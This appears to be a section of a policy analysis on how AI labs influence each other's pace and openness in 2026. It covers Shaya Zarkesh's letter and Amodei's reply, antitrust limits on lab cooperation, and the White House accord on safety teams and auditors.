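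The labs have influenced each other's openness more clearly than their speed. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" when he published Anthropic's loss curve, 12 days after Pachocki published OpenAI's. Labs normally guard these figures closely, so OpenAI's example almost certainly explains the timing. OpenAI also promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had. Government pressure and OpenAI's own accident could also explain that promise, and giving evaluators access does not by itself slow development.

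### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning and later led a team that built internal research tools. He quit in the late summer of 2026. On November 26 Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argued that Anthropic's good intentions had become an obstacle to slowing down. His argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic's staff believe that the company is more likely than its competitors to do good with powerful AI.
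2. They therefore think the world is better off if Anthropic stays ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety.
3. Staying ahead speeds up the race and pushes OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.
4. Anthropic can justify speeding up the race only if its competitors are worse, so its staff have a motive to keep distrusting them.
5. That distrust makes it harder to agree on a slowdown, because any agreement will require judgment calls and some good faith.

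Anthropic scored slightly higher than OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which gives some support to the belief that Anthropic is more careful, but such a small difference is a weak justification for a faster race. Zarkesh cites Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and its retreat on data retention as evidence of compromise. The dropped promise is the better example because the company itself gave competition as a reason. The dispute over data retention ended with a system that still monitors customers for attacks.

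Anthropic's success has probably added to the pressure on its rivals, but OpenAI would have faced pressure anyway, since Google's Gemini 3 caused OpenAI's code red in 2025. Zarkesh also says that Anthropic has accelerated AI development in China through distillation.

His claim that Anthropic's staff have a motive to distrust competitors is the hardest to test, because outsiders cannot easily tell a biased judgment from a fair one. Jacob Coxon, who also resigned from Anthropic, described a similar attitude toward OpenAI. But two people who left unhappy are a small sample, and OpenAI's record gives Anthropic's staff some grounds for distrust. Similar distrust has also led people to start new labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

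EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes Zarkesh's conclusion that leading by example is difficult "when you have alienated the people you are trying to influence". He now thinks he was "far too cynical" about Altman, and he criticized Amodei for mentioning OpenAI's loss figures dismissively. Kaplan's reply a few days later was much warmer, so distrust has not stopped the two companies from exchanging data. Distrust could matter more if one of them had to give up a lead.

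EconoTimes reports no response from Anthropic to the letter, but four days after Zarkesh published it, Amodei defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He accepted part of the criticism, writing that a company in the lead has more influence over others' safety practices but also accelerates the field. He argued that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

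Critics dispute both the need to lead and the case against pausing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes Amodei's admission that a company can have some influence on others' safety practices without being in first place. He argues that Anthropic's race to build the best models leads others to race as well, and that its standards are still far too low to justify this. Lifland agrees with Amodei that the United States should not let China win, but expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. By Amodei's estimate, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown that long would need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if China refused to negotiate.

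### Whether antitrust law prevents cooperation

Labs that agreed to slow down could face lawsuits, because antitrust law forbids many agreements that reduce competition. If three labs agreed not to release new models for three months, their customers would have to keep paying for older ones. A court might treat this like any other agreement among competitors to restrict supply, even if the labs' motive was safety.

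On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Companies that make similar decisions independently do not normally break antitrust law, so the subscribers will need more evidence than public statements of support. But the lawsuit gives the labs' lawyers a reason to discourage direct talks between the companies.

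The companies disagree about how much the law limits coordination. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Both can be right, since the law restricts sharing test results much less than it restricts agreeing on when to release models.

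Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways labs could cooperate, from testing each other's models and reporting accidents to pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold. He argues that fear of an antitrust case can discourage labs from cooperating even if the case would fail. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognizing that competitors sometimes need to work together. Felstead proposes new official guidance and legal protection modeled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

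Pachocki's proposal may avoid some of the legal risk because, in Kaplan's description, each lab would adopt the limits individually. But without a signed agreement, each lab can rely less on the others to keep to the limits. A law that set the pace for every lab would solve both problems, which is one argument for the legislation Amodei wants. Antitrust law cannot explain why labs do not slow down alone, because a company can delay its own model without any agreement.

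### The White House accord

The companies' broadest joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

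Auditors chosen by the companies will therefore start work before the standards exist. The commitment is still significant for OpenAI and xAI. In September, New York Assembly member Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, Axios reported. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The commitment covers all five main American labs, so paying for an audit puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

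The accord is voluntary, so missing the December deadline would not by itself break the law. The government could still put pressure on a company that missed it, as it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and excluded Anthropic from military work. California's SB 53 might also require a company to keep the commitment if the company wrote it into its safety framework. But the December and January deadlines concern safety teams, audits and controls, and a lab could meet all of them without slowing down.
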